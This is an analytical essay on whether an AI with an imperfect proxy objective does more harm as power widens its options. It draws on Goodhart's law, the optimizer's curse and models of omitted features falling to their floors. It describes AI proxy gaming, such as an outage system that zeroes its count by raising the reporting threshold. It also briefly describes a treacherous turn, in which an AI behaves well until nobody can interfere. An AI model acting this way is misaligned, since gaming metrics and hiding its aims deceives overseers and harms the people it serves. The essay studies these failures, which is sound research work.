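# Whether more power makes an AI with an imperfect objective behave worse

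## Getting worse without a change of values

The objective that developers write down or train into an AI system usually differs a little from what they want. AI safety researchers have long suspected that this difference matters more as the system gains power. A slightly wrong objective may do no harm when the system can choose among only a few actions, but a great deal of harm when it can choose among many. The system would then behave worse even though its values had not changed.

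Suppose an electricity company puts an AI system in charge of keeping outages low and scores it by the number reported each month, counting only outages that last at least thirty minutes. At first the system can only schedule repairs and maintenance. The best it can do is replace worn lines before they fail and station crews near likely faults, which reduces the count from, say, 100 a month to 70. Customers are better off, and the company lets the system set the reporting threshold as well. The system still selects for a low count, as it did before, but it can now bring the count to zero by raising the threshold from thirty minutes to a hundred years. No new outage can enter the count for a century, so every repair schedule scores the same, and the score doesn't penalize leaving the crews idle while the lines decay.

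The case is invented and is a simpler version of the grid-operating coding agent that Marklund and colleagues discuss. The company's *intended objective* is that customers have electricity. The *proxy*, the imperfect objective that stands in for the intended one, is the count of reported outages. The *option set* contains all the outcomes the system can bring about. *Authority*, meaning the permissions and roles that people formally grant to a system, widens the option set, and new skills or resources can widen it too.

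A system can also get worse without gaining new options. Suppose the company never hands over the thresholds but installs a faster version that compares millions of repair schedules instead of dozens. A fault that has already lasted thirty minutes stays in the count whatever happens next, so the schedules with the best scores send every crew to the newer faults and leave the old ones for last. Those schedules were always in the option set, but the weaker search never found them. *Search strength* is how thoroughly a system finds the options that score highest on its proxy. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly outcomes are selected for the proxy, and it grows with search strength and with the option set.

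Having more options can make a system do worse if it maximizes a proxy instead of the intended objective. Let V be the intended objective and U the proxy, and suppose the set of options grows without losing any. Neither the best available U nor the best available V can fall, because every old option remains. A system that maximized V without mistakes would therefore never do worse with more options. But a system that maximizes U takes the option with the highest U, and V at that option may be anything, including lower than before. The good repair schedule is still available after the promotion, but it no longer has the highest U.

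### Four explanations for the same decline

An engineer who sees good service before the promotion and bad service after it has at least four explanations to choose from.

The system's values may have changed. Perhaps the company retrained it for the new role and the retraining left it with a different objective.

Another possibility is that the system's values were bad all along and the promotion revealed them. In that case, the system scheduled repairs well because an early misstep would have kept it from being promoted. Arbital's *Context disaster*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), uses the common name for this, a "treacherous turn".

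A third possibility is that the proxy stayed the same, but the option that scores highest on it is now an extreme one that the system could not reach before. The entry's label for this is "more options, more problems".

Finally, small errors may simply have multiplied. A scheduler that sends one crew in two hundred to the wrong street wastes a few trips a month in one town and thousands across a continent, but the share of wasted trips and the balance of good to harm stay the same. When a system with an unchanged proxy selects a new extreme option, however, the harm can come to outweigh the good.

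The question here is whether an AI with an imperfect objective behaves worse when more power gives it more extreme options and its objective stays the same. Changed values, hidden values and scale alone can each do damage even without this effect.

Revoking the new permission would distinguish some of these explanations. A system whose values had changed might keep behaving badly with its old permissions, while one with an unchanged proxy would return to good repair schedules because those would again be its highest-scoring options. But a system with hidden bad values might also return to them to earn another promotion, and its behaviour would look the same.

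Arbital formally distinguishes "more options, more problems" from a treacherous turn by what the AI foresees. Zero represents the value, by human standards, of never running the AI. Under "more options, more problems", the programmers and the AI both expect the early policy to come out above zero, and the AI's choice falls below zero only later, when it has a wider space of policies. In a treacherous turn, the programmers expect a result above zero, while the AI already expects one below.

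The entry's example is an AI that maximizes smiles. While it is weak, it can make people smile only by doing its work well. With more ability, it could administer heroin or fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, and the same criterion would rank these higher. A better understanding of people is also enough to make the AI deceptive, even if its objective stays the same. If it can predict that administering heroin would lead its programmers to rewrite its objective, it would get the most smiles in the long run by behaving well until nobody can interfere.

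### How this differs from corruption

The saying "power tends to corrupt" comes from a letter that the English historian Lord Acton wrote to his colleague Mandell Creighton on 5 April 1887, the first in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*. Acton thought Creighton's history of the papacy was far too gentle with the popes who had built the Inquisition. He refused to presume that popes and kings had done no wrong, and wrote that any presumption should be against holders of power, "increasing as the power increases". He added that great men are almost always bad men, even when they exercise influence and not authority, and that authority corrupts them further.

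Acton's remark seems to combine two of the explanations above, that people were bad before they took office and that office changes them. Neither is needed to explain why the outage system behaves worse with more power. Its objective is the same as when it was scheduling repairs, and nobody would have called that objective wicked then.

Corruption in Acton's sense may also not carry over to machines. In his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued that the human tendency to abuse power evolved because ancestors who exploited their position left more descendants. He wrote that a well-designed AI would no more develop this tendency spontaneously than its transistors would start to bleed. The evolutionary explanation is a conjecture, and an AI that wouldn't develop the tendency spontaneously might still copy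 it from the human writing it was trained on. But even if Yudkowsky was right about corruption, the outage system would still raise its thresholds.

What a system does depends on its options as well as its motivations, and in people the two are easy to confuse. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, distinguishes "motivation control" from "option control". He observes that societies do not ask their members to be trustworthy with arbitrary options or amounts of power. They teach children that theft is wrong but also make theft difficult. When a promotion makes theft easy, a person's behavior may depend on a part of their motivation that never mattered before.

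### Goodhart's law and its variants

Economists met the problem of the broken proxy well before AI researchers did. In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country chose the measure of money that had had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an account reposted by a central-banking blog, the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that the oil shock and other disturbances would explain some of this, but that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that governments had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a humorous aside and based it on limited observation. It became known as *Goodhart's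 law*, the principle that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once someone makes it a target.

The law covers several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four.

In the *regressional* variant, choosing the option with the highest proxy score also selects for error in the proxy, so the measure of money that had looked steadiest probably looked that way partly by luck. In the *causal* variant, someone changes the proxy without advancing the goal. For example, a teacher who wants pupils to learn might just raise their grades. In the *adversarial* variant, another agent exploits the proxy for its own ends. In a story from colonial India that may be legendary, officials paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

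The *extremal* variant matters most here. People trust a proxy because it tracks the goal in ordinary conditions, but strong selection for the proxy moves the world into extreme conditions where it no longer does. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen.

One is that the proxy was too simple a model from the start, and its error was too small to notice in the range that people had observed. Suppose engineers measure how some quantity x relates to what they want, for values of x from 0 to 5. The true relation is V = x − x²/100. At x = 5 the second term takes away only 0.25, so they reasonably leave it out and use U = x as the proxy. The system's rule is to make x as large as it can:

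| Largest x the system can reach | Proxy U | Intended objective V |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.75 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 200 | 200 | −200 |

Extending the system's reach from 5 to 50 improves the outcome, and anyone judging by results would be tempted to extend it again. Beyond 50, every further gain in the proxy lowers the intended objective, which is what *overoptimization* means. At 200, the outcome is far worse than if the system had done nothing.

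Better data could have prevented the engineers' error, because a single formula held throughout and they had missed part of it. The other cause of extremal failure is a change of regime, where the relationship itself differs from one region to another. For example, wind speed depends on height in one way within the lowest layer of the atmosphere and in another way above it, so someone who had learned the lower rule perfectly would still predict wind speeds incorrectly higher up.

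This makes extremal failures hard to predict. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, that the proxy may never break down under weak optimization. They also suggest a rough order in which failures tend to appear as optimization gets stronger: regressional, then causal, then extremal, then adversarial. They offer this order as a rule of thumb, without experimental evidence. If it is right, fixing the failures seen in a weak system is little guide to the failures a stronger system will have.

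The categories overlap, and the outage case falls into two of them. Changing the threshold is a causal failure because it changes the count without affecting the power lines. It is also an extremal failure because a count of zero is far outside the range in which the company could learn anything about its service from reports. Demski and Garrabrant also leave open which category applies to systems that seize control of their own reward signal. The category matters less for the effect of power than the fact that the option was not available before.

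### Goodhart's Curse

In *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in the encyclopedia Arbital, Yudkowsky made an early and blunt claim that the problem grows with the AI's power. The name combines Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse, a result from decision analysis that whoever picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. In the entry's example, five actions are each worth $10, with estimates typically off by about $2, and another five each lose $20, with estimates typically off by about $100. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of the ten estimates belongs to a losing action about nine times in ten.

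Yudkowsky applies this to values. If an AI maximizes a proxy U for human values V, the options that score highest on U will disproportionately be ones where U overstates V, so a search for the highest U will tend to find one of them. A more powerful AI searches a larger space, so smaller flaws in the definition of U start to matter. He stresses that this takes no malice, because the AI is only looking for very large values of U, which is where these errors are concentrated.

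According to the entry, nobody had yet worked out convincingly when the curse applies, and it gives a counterexample. If U and V follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, the option with the highest U also has the highest expected V, and its V will probably be very high. That V will fall short of U, but searching harder still raises the expected V. An imperfect proxy therefore doesn't by itself make more power harmful.

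*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) distinguishes three outcomes for the goal as selection for the proxy becomes ever stricter. The goal may keep rising to its maximum, the proxy may lose its correlation with the goal so that further optimization achieves nothing, or the goal may sink to its minimum.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the worst of these is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under strong optimization. They reason that training on finite data with finite computing power always leaves some gap between the intended objective and the learned one, and that nobody can say in advance at what point that gap becomes dangerous. It is hard to dispute that a gap remains. Not knowing when it becomes dangerous is a good reason for caution about widening a system's options, but it doesn't show that harm is the default. The likelihood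 of harm depends on the shape of the error and on which options the new power adds.

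## Which limits power removes: more resources or fewer protections

The electricity company could give its system more power by hiring more repair crews or by letting the system waive a rule that no customer waits longer than two days for a repair. More crews would let the system reach new faults sooner, and the rule would still require it to repair the old ones within two days. If the system could waive the rule, it could leave old faults for months, since repairing them doesn't lower the count. Neither change alters the system's proxy, but the waiver is much more dangerous for the customers.

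In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a mathematical model to study when optimizing an incomplete proxy does more harm than good. In the model, these two kinds of power are separate quantities.

### A world with a budget and floors

The model describes the state of the world with n numbers, each measuring one feature that people care about. The intended objective V increases with each feature if the others stay the same.

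Two limits determine which states are possible, and these states form the option set. The first limit is a budget. Raising any feature raises a state's cost, which can't exceed a fixed amount. The second is a *floor* for each feature, the lowest level it can have.

The proxy U depends on only k of the n features (k < n) and rises with each of those k. The others are the *unmentioned features*. The AI changes the world step by step, always within the budget, until its proxy score approaches the highest available. It can take any route that meets these conditions.

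Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation system. People care about four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. V is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are finite, so the squares of the features can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers build their proxy from revenue and engagement quality. In the simulation, V rose at first, levelled off and then fell below its starting level. The same happened with every other pair of features as the proxy.

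If no feature can go below zero, the best possible system provides 5 of each, for a total of 20, while one that maximizes revenue plus engagement quality ends up providing about 7.07 of each of those two and no diversity or well-being, for a total of about 14.1.

### Why unmentioned features fall to their floors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the AI's optimization settles on a final state, every feature the objective doesn't mention is at its lowest possible value in that state. The philosopher Sven Neth examines their model in detail in *Against Proxy Optimization* and gives a smaller example that makes the proof easy to follow.

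Suppose the world has two features, x and y, such as happiness and beauty. The intended objective is V = x + y, but the proxy is U = x, perhaps because nobody knows how to measure beauty. The budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each further unit of a feature uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. Both features have a floor of 0. The world starts at x = 3 and y = 3, which uses 16 of the budget and gives V = 6.

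Suppose the AI stopped at x = 4 and y = 2, where it has spent the whole budget. Lowering y to 1 would free 2 units of the budget and leave the proxy score unchanged. Spending those 2 units on x would raise it to 4.17. So the AI had not reached the highest proxy score, and the same argument applies at y = 1.

The general proof takes the same steps. If a feature the proxy omits is above its floor, the AI can lower it slightly without affecting the proxy score, then use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes. A state with an omitted feature above its floor therefore never has the highest proxy score.

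The table follows an AI that spends the spare budget first and only then begins to give up y:

| x (the proxy) | y | Intended objective V |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

This is overoptimization within a fixed set of options. A system whose search was too weak to get past the second row would look like a success, because the best possible V is only 6.64. A stronger search would take it to the bottom row.

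The proof depends on all features competing for one budget, but in reality some features help to produce others. A farm that maximizes only its harvest still has a reason to look after the soil. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude such cases by assuming that raising a feature always uses some of the budget. The farm would not let the soil's fertility fall to its minimum, but would keep it only as high as the harvest required. Anything else that people valued in the land, such as its birds, would still have no protection.

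### When the floor is a bad place to end

Driving a feature that the proxy omits to its minimum isn't always harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal", and Neth gives a case in which it is the best one. Suppose the resource limit is x + y ≤ 5, the intended objective is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Each unit of x that the AI gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so maximizing the proxy leads to the same state as maximizing the intended objective.

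To rule out such cases, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness. Ignoring the floors, the set of all states that fit the budget and are worth at least some amount must be closed and bounded, whatever the amount. Loosely, changing the world further and further in one direction eventually leads to a state that exceeds the budget or is worth too little. The example with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 meets the condition because neither feature can exceed 4.32, so if one keeps falling, the other cannot make up for it.

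They prove that compactness holds exactly when, for any outcome, however bad, there is a floor low enough that optimizing the proxy leads to that outcome or a worse one. In the example, a floor of −105 for y is enough to bring V below −100.

Neth objects that compactness is too weak, because the theorem describes what happens if some floor is low enough, and the actual floors may not be. Suppose the world starts at x = 2 and y = 2, worth 4. Compactness still holds and the AI still drives y to 0, but the world ends up worth 4.25. People are slightly better off than before because the floor stopped the AI from lowering y any further.

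He also objects that compactness is too strong, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. If no state is worth less than −50, for example, then every state that the resources allow is worth at least −50, and the set of these states has no lower end once the floors are ignored. But a limit on how bad things can get doesn't make a proxy safe. Neth passes x + y through an S-shaped function that keeps every value between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of states. Compactness then fails, but the AI still moves to the same corner, and people still rank that corner below the start.

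Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every best possible state, at least one feature omitted from the proxy is above its floor. An AI that maximizes the proxy then can't end in a best state, because it leaves all the omitted features at their floors. Neth supports this condition by comparing the features to parties bargaining over fixed resources. A fair bargain would be unlikely to give every omitted party nothing.

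Minimal Balance implies only that the AI misses the best outcome, so the result could still be much better than the present. *Actual Balance* implies that maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now. It holds if some feature the proxy omits is now above its floor and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. Neth's example is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. It might gain from publishing more papers of slightly less significance, but if the papers had no significance, its research would be worse than today's, however many it published.

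Actual Balance seems the right condition for asking whether an AI makes things worse. It needs only a ranking of states, and it avoids both objections to compactness. But whether it holds depends on the option set as well as on people's values. It holds from a start of (3, 3) with floors of 0, because no state the AI can reach with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25, but it fails from (2, 2). Giving the AI more power can therefore change whether the condition holds, even if everyone's values stay the same.

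### Same values, different options

V = x + y, the proxy U = x and the starting point (3, 3) stay fixed here, and only the budget L and the floor b of y change. The AI always ends with y at b and spends the rest of the budget on x, so V ends at b + log₂(L − 2^b).

Neth defines two measures of the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is how far the result falls short of the best possible state. *Actual proxy loss* is how far it falls below the starting state, so it is negative if people end up better off.

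| Budget | Floor of y | Final x | Final V | Best possible V | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 6.64 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| 20 | −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 | 6.64 | 12.32 | 11.68 |
| 200 | 0 | 7.64 | 7.64 | 13.29 | 5.65 | −1.64 |
| 200 | −10 | 7.64 | −2.36 | 13.29 | 15.64 | 8.36 |

Lowering the floor to −10 raises x by only 0.07, because at y = 0 the feature was using just 1 unit of a budget of 20 and there was little left to free. V falls by almost 10. The final step from −9 to −10 adds about 0.00007 to x and lowers V by about 1. A maximizer still takes that step because its proxy gives y no weight.

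A budget ten times as large has the opposite effect. Since y is already at 0, the AI can only put the extra resources into x, which people also value, and V ends above its starting level of 6. Actual Balance no longer holds. But the ideal loss more than doubles, because an AI with a better objective could have done far more with the same budget. Whether the richer AI behaves "worse" depends on whether one compares the result with the world before or with the world it could have made. Neth uses ideal loss to decide when finding out what people really value is worth the resources it takes, and by that measure it is more worthwhile in the richer world.

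Resources make up for a lost floor very slowly. With the floor at −10, the budget would have to grow from 20 to about 19,500 before V returned to 4.25.

The gain from a larger budget also depends on x being able to make up for a loss of y. Suppose instead that V is the smaller of the two features, as it might be if they were food and water. V then starts at 3, and the AI lowers it to 0 whether the budget is 20 or 200, or to −10 if the floor is −10. In this case, the result depends on the floor and not on the budget.

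Raising a floor has the reverse effect. If y could not go below 3, the AI would stop at 6.58 even with the same defective proxy, only 0.06 short of the best possible state. Besides updating the proxy along the way, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest a similar approach, in which the AI leaves unchanged every feature the proxy doesn't mention. They show that any gain in a suitably built proxy is then an equal gain in V. They admit the approach is hard to carry out, because the set of such features is presumably large and unknown.

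The floors can matter even when the proxy names every feature. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies of this kind, in which only the exchange rates between features are wrong. In one example, an AI runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals it serves and the satisfaction of its customers. It may still serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction entirely.

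Their theorem concerns the frontier of the option set, the states in which no feature can rise unless another falls. If the option set is bounded, then for any frontier state, some proxy that rises with every feature still leads the AI there. How bad the result can be therefore depends on the worst frontier state. In the example with a budget of 20, the worst frontier states are worth 4.25 when both floors are 0. Lowering the floor of y to −10 adds a frontier state worth −5.68.

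This proves that such a proxy exists, but Cross and colleagues say they have not shown it to be likely. In the worked example, the proxy would have to be a strange one. If it is a weighted sum, the AI reaches y = −10 only when y counts for less than about a twenty-thousandth as much as x. With a weight of one hundredth, the AI stops near y = −2.3, where V is about 2. That is still well below the starting level of 6, but V falls much less than it does when the proxy leaves y out.

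These figures are all for an ideal optimizer with as much time as it needs. The theorems don't establish how quickly a feature the objective omits will fall, and people may replace the system long before that feature nears the floor. Neth concedes this but thinks it would be foolish to count on proxies failing only after everyone is dead.

The model also leaves out uncertainty. Neth shows that the results still hold if each number stands for the expected level of a feature. But V then can't depend on how features vary together, so it is the same whether two safeguards fail on different days or at the same time.

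Assuming that the AI is a perfect maximizer matters most when comparing floors with budgets, because the damage from a lower floor comes from exchanges that barely improve the proxy. If the AI ignored any exchange that gained less than 0.01 of x per unit of y given up, it would stop at y = −2 with the floor at −10, and V would end at about 2.3 instead of −5.68. People would still lose from the lower floor, but far less.

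### What political authority adds

Money and skill mostly act like a larger budget, letting their holder produce more. Political authority can do this too, but it also lets its holder change the rules that protect other people.

In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power. *Infrastructural power* is the capacity to carry out decisions throughout a territory, for example by taxing incomes at source. *Despotic power* is the range of actions that rulers can take without routinely negotiating with groups outside the state. A Chinese emperor could in principle do as he liked with any subject, but he had little means of reaching most of them. In modern Western democracies, by contrast, officials reach into everyone's daily life but can do little to change the fundamental rules unless a strong social movement backs them.

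Infrastructural power resembles the budget in the model, and despotic power resembles the ability to lower floors. The match isn't exact, because the state's limited reach once protected people too. Mann notes that before about 1850 no state could assess a person's income without the consent of that person or their neighbours and kin. Better administration removed this floor even where rulers gained no new right to ignore anyone. Mann treats the two kinds of power as independent but expects some connection in practice. A state with more reach makes more binding rules, which makes despotic power over individuals and marginal groups more likely, so the weakest people would lose their floors first.

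Legal theory describes the same protections more precisely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) defines a legal *power* as the ability to change one's own or someone else's rights and duties. A person has an *immunity* when others lack that ability. For example, the US Congress can't impose a duty on citizens to kneel daily before a cross, so citizens have an immunity that is part of their religious freedom.

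An immunity works like a floor as long as the system obeys the law. It rules out any state of the world that the system could reach only by changing a right it can't change, however high that state would score on the proxy. Some rights also protect things that no designer has listed. For example, a homeowner who can refuse to sell can protect what she values about the house without explaining it to anyone.

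According to the entry, powers to alter the authority of others are a defining part of every developed legal and political system. Political authority therefore tends to bring the more dangerous kind of power. Other kinds of power can also reduce protections, as when a rich company pays lobbyists to weaken a law, but the company still has to persuade someone who holds office. An official or an AI with the authority to change the law can do it directly.

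Political authority can also raise floors, as legislatures often do when they set safety standards or minimum wages. An AI that maximizes a proxy would have no reason to raise the floor of a feature the proxy omits, since a higher floor could only restrict the AI. If it could set the floor of y in the worked example, it would lower that floor to gain the extra 0.07.

Governments have begun to use AI to help with the rulemaking that sets such protections. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with AI. A department staff member said the agency had already drafted an unpublished aviation rule this way. E&E News' *Trump team eyes deep reg cuts with help from AI* describes a tool that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting operation, built to find federal rules to cut. According to a DOGE presentation, the government could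 eliminate half of federal regulations.

Drafting a rule or proposing its removal takes much less authority than enacting the change, and neither report shows an AI with the authority to enact one. If an AI had that authority, the choice of proxy would matter a great deal. If officials scored the system by the number of rules it removed, whatever the rules protected would be an unmentioned feature, so removing a rule that keeps aircraft apart would earn the same score as removing one that requires an obsolete form.

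## Choosing the best of more options: when error outgrows value

In the budget model, anyone who reads the proxy can see which features it leaves out. Often, though, nobody knows where a proxy is wrong, and its error varies from option to option, seemingly at random. The electricity company might score repair schedules by a forecast of outages, which would rate some schedules too high and others too low. A more powerful system would then pick the highest-scoring schedule from a larger pool. Whether customers gain from the larger pool depends on how often the forecast is badly wrong, and on whether its largest errors overrate the worst schedules.

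### The optimizer's curse

The optimizer's curse applies even if each estimate is right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) illustrates this with three options that are all worth zero. Their estimates follow bell curves around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision-maker who picks that option and trusts its estimate will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average.

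The general reason is that the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and this second estimate is right on average. So the highest estimate is, on average, at least as high as the best option's true value. The chosen option can't be worth more than that, and it is often worth less.

The effect weakens when the options' true values differ, but less than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their *Correction* (2007) fixes a simulation error, which raises the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the three true values lie one standard deviation apart, although the decision-maker still picks the best option 73% of the time. The effect also grows with the number of options. For thirty options whose true value is zero, the highest estimate would average about 2.

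The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler's remedy was hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which pulls each estimate back towards what one would have expected before seeing it. This removes the disappointment, but it can change the ranking, and so the choice, only when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose true values have mean 0 and variance 1. An estimate of 2 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1, while an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 9 shrinks to 0.3, so the option with the lower estimate is chosen. Making this correction requires knowing which estimates are noisier.

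### When a larger pool still helps

Even so, a larger pool can still help, as in Arbital's counterexample with bell curves. Let each option's proxy score U be its true value V plus an error, where the value and the error are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since the two vary equally, one should expect half of any score to be value and half to be error. The averages for the chosen option are then:

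| Pool size | Proxy score | True value | Overestimate | Best true value in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The overestimate and the true value both triple. The system also falls further short of the best option, by about 0.5 in the smallest pool and 1.4 in the largest. This is a growing ideal loss in Neth's sense, but people still do better each time the pool grows. A noisier proxy would slow the gains without reversing them.

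This happens because bell curves thin out very fast. The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that fewer than 1% of the values more than four standard deviations above the mean are more than five above it. A score of 8 could come from a value of 4 and an error of 4, or from a value of 0 and an error of 8. With bell curves, the even split is about nine million times as likely, so a very high score is good evidence of a high value.

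### Heavy-tailed error

In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, extreme values are relatively common because the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. If the error in a score is heavy-tailed, a very high score may mean only that the error is very large.

For example, suppose half of all options are good and worth +1, and half are bad and worth −1. To score above a cutoff c, a good option needs an error above c − 1, and a bad option needs an error above c + 1. Good options far outnumber bad ones above the cutoff only as long as errors above c + 1 are much rarer than errors above c − 1.

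With bell-curve errors, the larger error becomes ever rarer in comparison as the cutoff rises. If errors are exponential, meaning that the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), the larger error is always about 7.4 times rarer. With a power law, where the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ for x above 1, the larger error is 1.8 times rarer at a cutoff of 10 and only 1.06 times rarer at 100. The table gives the average true value of the options that the system selects:

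| Options selected | Bell-curve error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 1 in 10 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.03 |

Under the power law, the average value peaks at 0.93 when the system keeps roughly the top half. With the same proxy, a system would look excellent when choosing from a handful of options but would do hardly better than chance when choosing from a million.

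Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both outcomes for error that is independent of value. If the error's tail thins out faster than any exponential and value has no upper limit, selecting for ever higher scores raises the expected value without limit. Their proof of the opposite result assumes that a huge sum of two independent errors almost always comes from one huge error rather than two large ones. If the tail of the true value is also sufficiently thinner than the tail of the error, the expected value falls back to that of an option picked at random.

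They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although value only falls back to where it started. A comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains the name by comparison with "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network that learns a second task loses its skill at the first but does not become much worse than random.

If true value is also heavy-tailed, the outcome depends on whether value or error has the heavier tail. For instance, a few research ideas may be worth vastly more than all the others, and an idea with an extremely high score may then be one of them.

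### Weak, strong and benign outcomes

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) classify these outcomes in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. They keep only the fraction α of options with the highest proxy scores and examine how M and G correlate within that group as α shrinks towards zero. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if the correlation falls to zero and *strong* if it becomes negative, in which case pushing the proxy higher lowers the goal.

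With bell curves, the correlation fades extremely slowly. If the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the goal's, the proxy remains informative until the system selects roughly the top one in 5 × 10²¹ options.

Strict selection does much more harm when the proxy's error follows a power law. For a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that as selection becomes stricter, the average goal value rises, peaks and then falls back to its unoptimized level. They derive a rough limit on how selective one should be. Under that limit, a proxy that has a 0.99 correlation with the goal across all options can support choosing the top 14%, but choosing the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

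These limits depend on the goal having a maximum. In another of their examples, the goal follows a power law with a thinner tail than the error, and the decline begins only at about the top one in four million. The error's standard deviation in that example is just 1/256 of the goal's. For log-normal error, which is also heavy-tailed, their numerical calculations suggest that the goal rises, falls and then rises again to a new high. They have no proof of this and warn that the computation may be unreliable.

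El-Mhamdi later revised the classification with Adrien Majka in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. The 2024 definitions look only at correlation, so they count the bell-curve case as weak even though the goal keeps growing. The 2025 definitions look at what happens to the goal itself, and they give that case its own label, *benign*. As a result, "strong" no longer means the same thing:

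| The goal under ever stricter selection | 2024 label | 2025 label |
|---|---|---|
| Rises towards its maximum while the correlation fades | weak | benign |
| Levels off below its maximum | weak | weak |
| Rises, then falls back to its average | strong | weak |
| Sinks to its minimum | strong | strong |

The two papers also introduce the error with opposite signs. The 2025 paper first defines ξ as the goal minus the proxy, but its theorems use the proxy minus the goal. A large positive ξ therefore means that the proxy overrates an option in the theorems of both papers.

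### Why independent error cannot do worse than chance

Heavy-tailed error can eliminate all the benefit of choosing from a larger pool. But as long as error is independent of value, the chosen option's expected value is still at least as high as an average option's.

To see why, suppose the options' true values are independent draws from one distribution. Pick any option, and hold its error and its rivals' scores fixed. It then wins when its true value exceeds some cutoff. If its error is 3 and the best rival scores 5, for example, the cutoff is 2. The cutoff depends only on the option's error and its rivals' scores, and the option's true value is independent of both. Learning that the option won therefore tells us only that its true value exceeds the cutoff, which can raise its expected value but never lower it. This holds for every combination of errors and rival scores, so it also holds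 on average, and the winner's expected value is at least that of an option picked at random.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the average option in a wide set may be terrible. If the outage system could set every switch on the grid, most combinations of settings would presumably black out the city. A weaker system that can only reorder repairs has a much better average option. Widening the set can therefore do great harm through independent error alone, if the new options are bad on average and the error is heavy-tailed enough.

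The result can be worse than the pool's average only if error and damage are linked. In Yudkowsky's example of the ten actions, those that lose money also have the noisiest estimates. A system that has only the five good actions gains $10. With all ten, it usually picks a losing one and averages about −$17, while a random pick would average −$5. The errors all follow bell curves, and none of the estimates is biased.

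When the error has heavy tails, the damage can be unlimited. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is slightly thicker where the goal is lower. Selecting more strongly for the proxy then drives the expected value of the goal towards minus infinity. Testing the proxy's average accuracy at each level of the goal would not reveal the problem.

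*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* gives a milder case, where the goal is never negative and averages 1, and low values tend to come with large errors. The average goal falls towards zero as the cutoff on the proxy rises. Oddly, it falls faster when the error has a thinner tail. But if we measure optimization by the fraction of options selected instead of by the cutoff, the shape of the tail makes almost no difference, because the average goal is roughly equal to that fraction. Keeping the top thousandth leaves about a thousandth of the original value.

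A link between error and value need not be harmful. The same paper shows that the bell-curve result still holds with such a link, as long as value varies more than error. The link is harmful when the largest errors go with the worst outcomes.

There are reasons to expect such links in practice. In the budget model, the proxy overrates a state most when the omitted feature is at its floor. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* adds that complicated plans are likely to have larger effects, good or bad, and to be harder to evaluate. If so, the options that come with power would have both the widest errors and the highest stakes. But the opposite can also happen. A mathematical proof written in a formal language may be a great achievement and still be easy for a computer to check.

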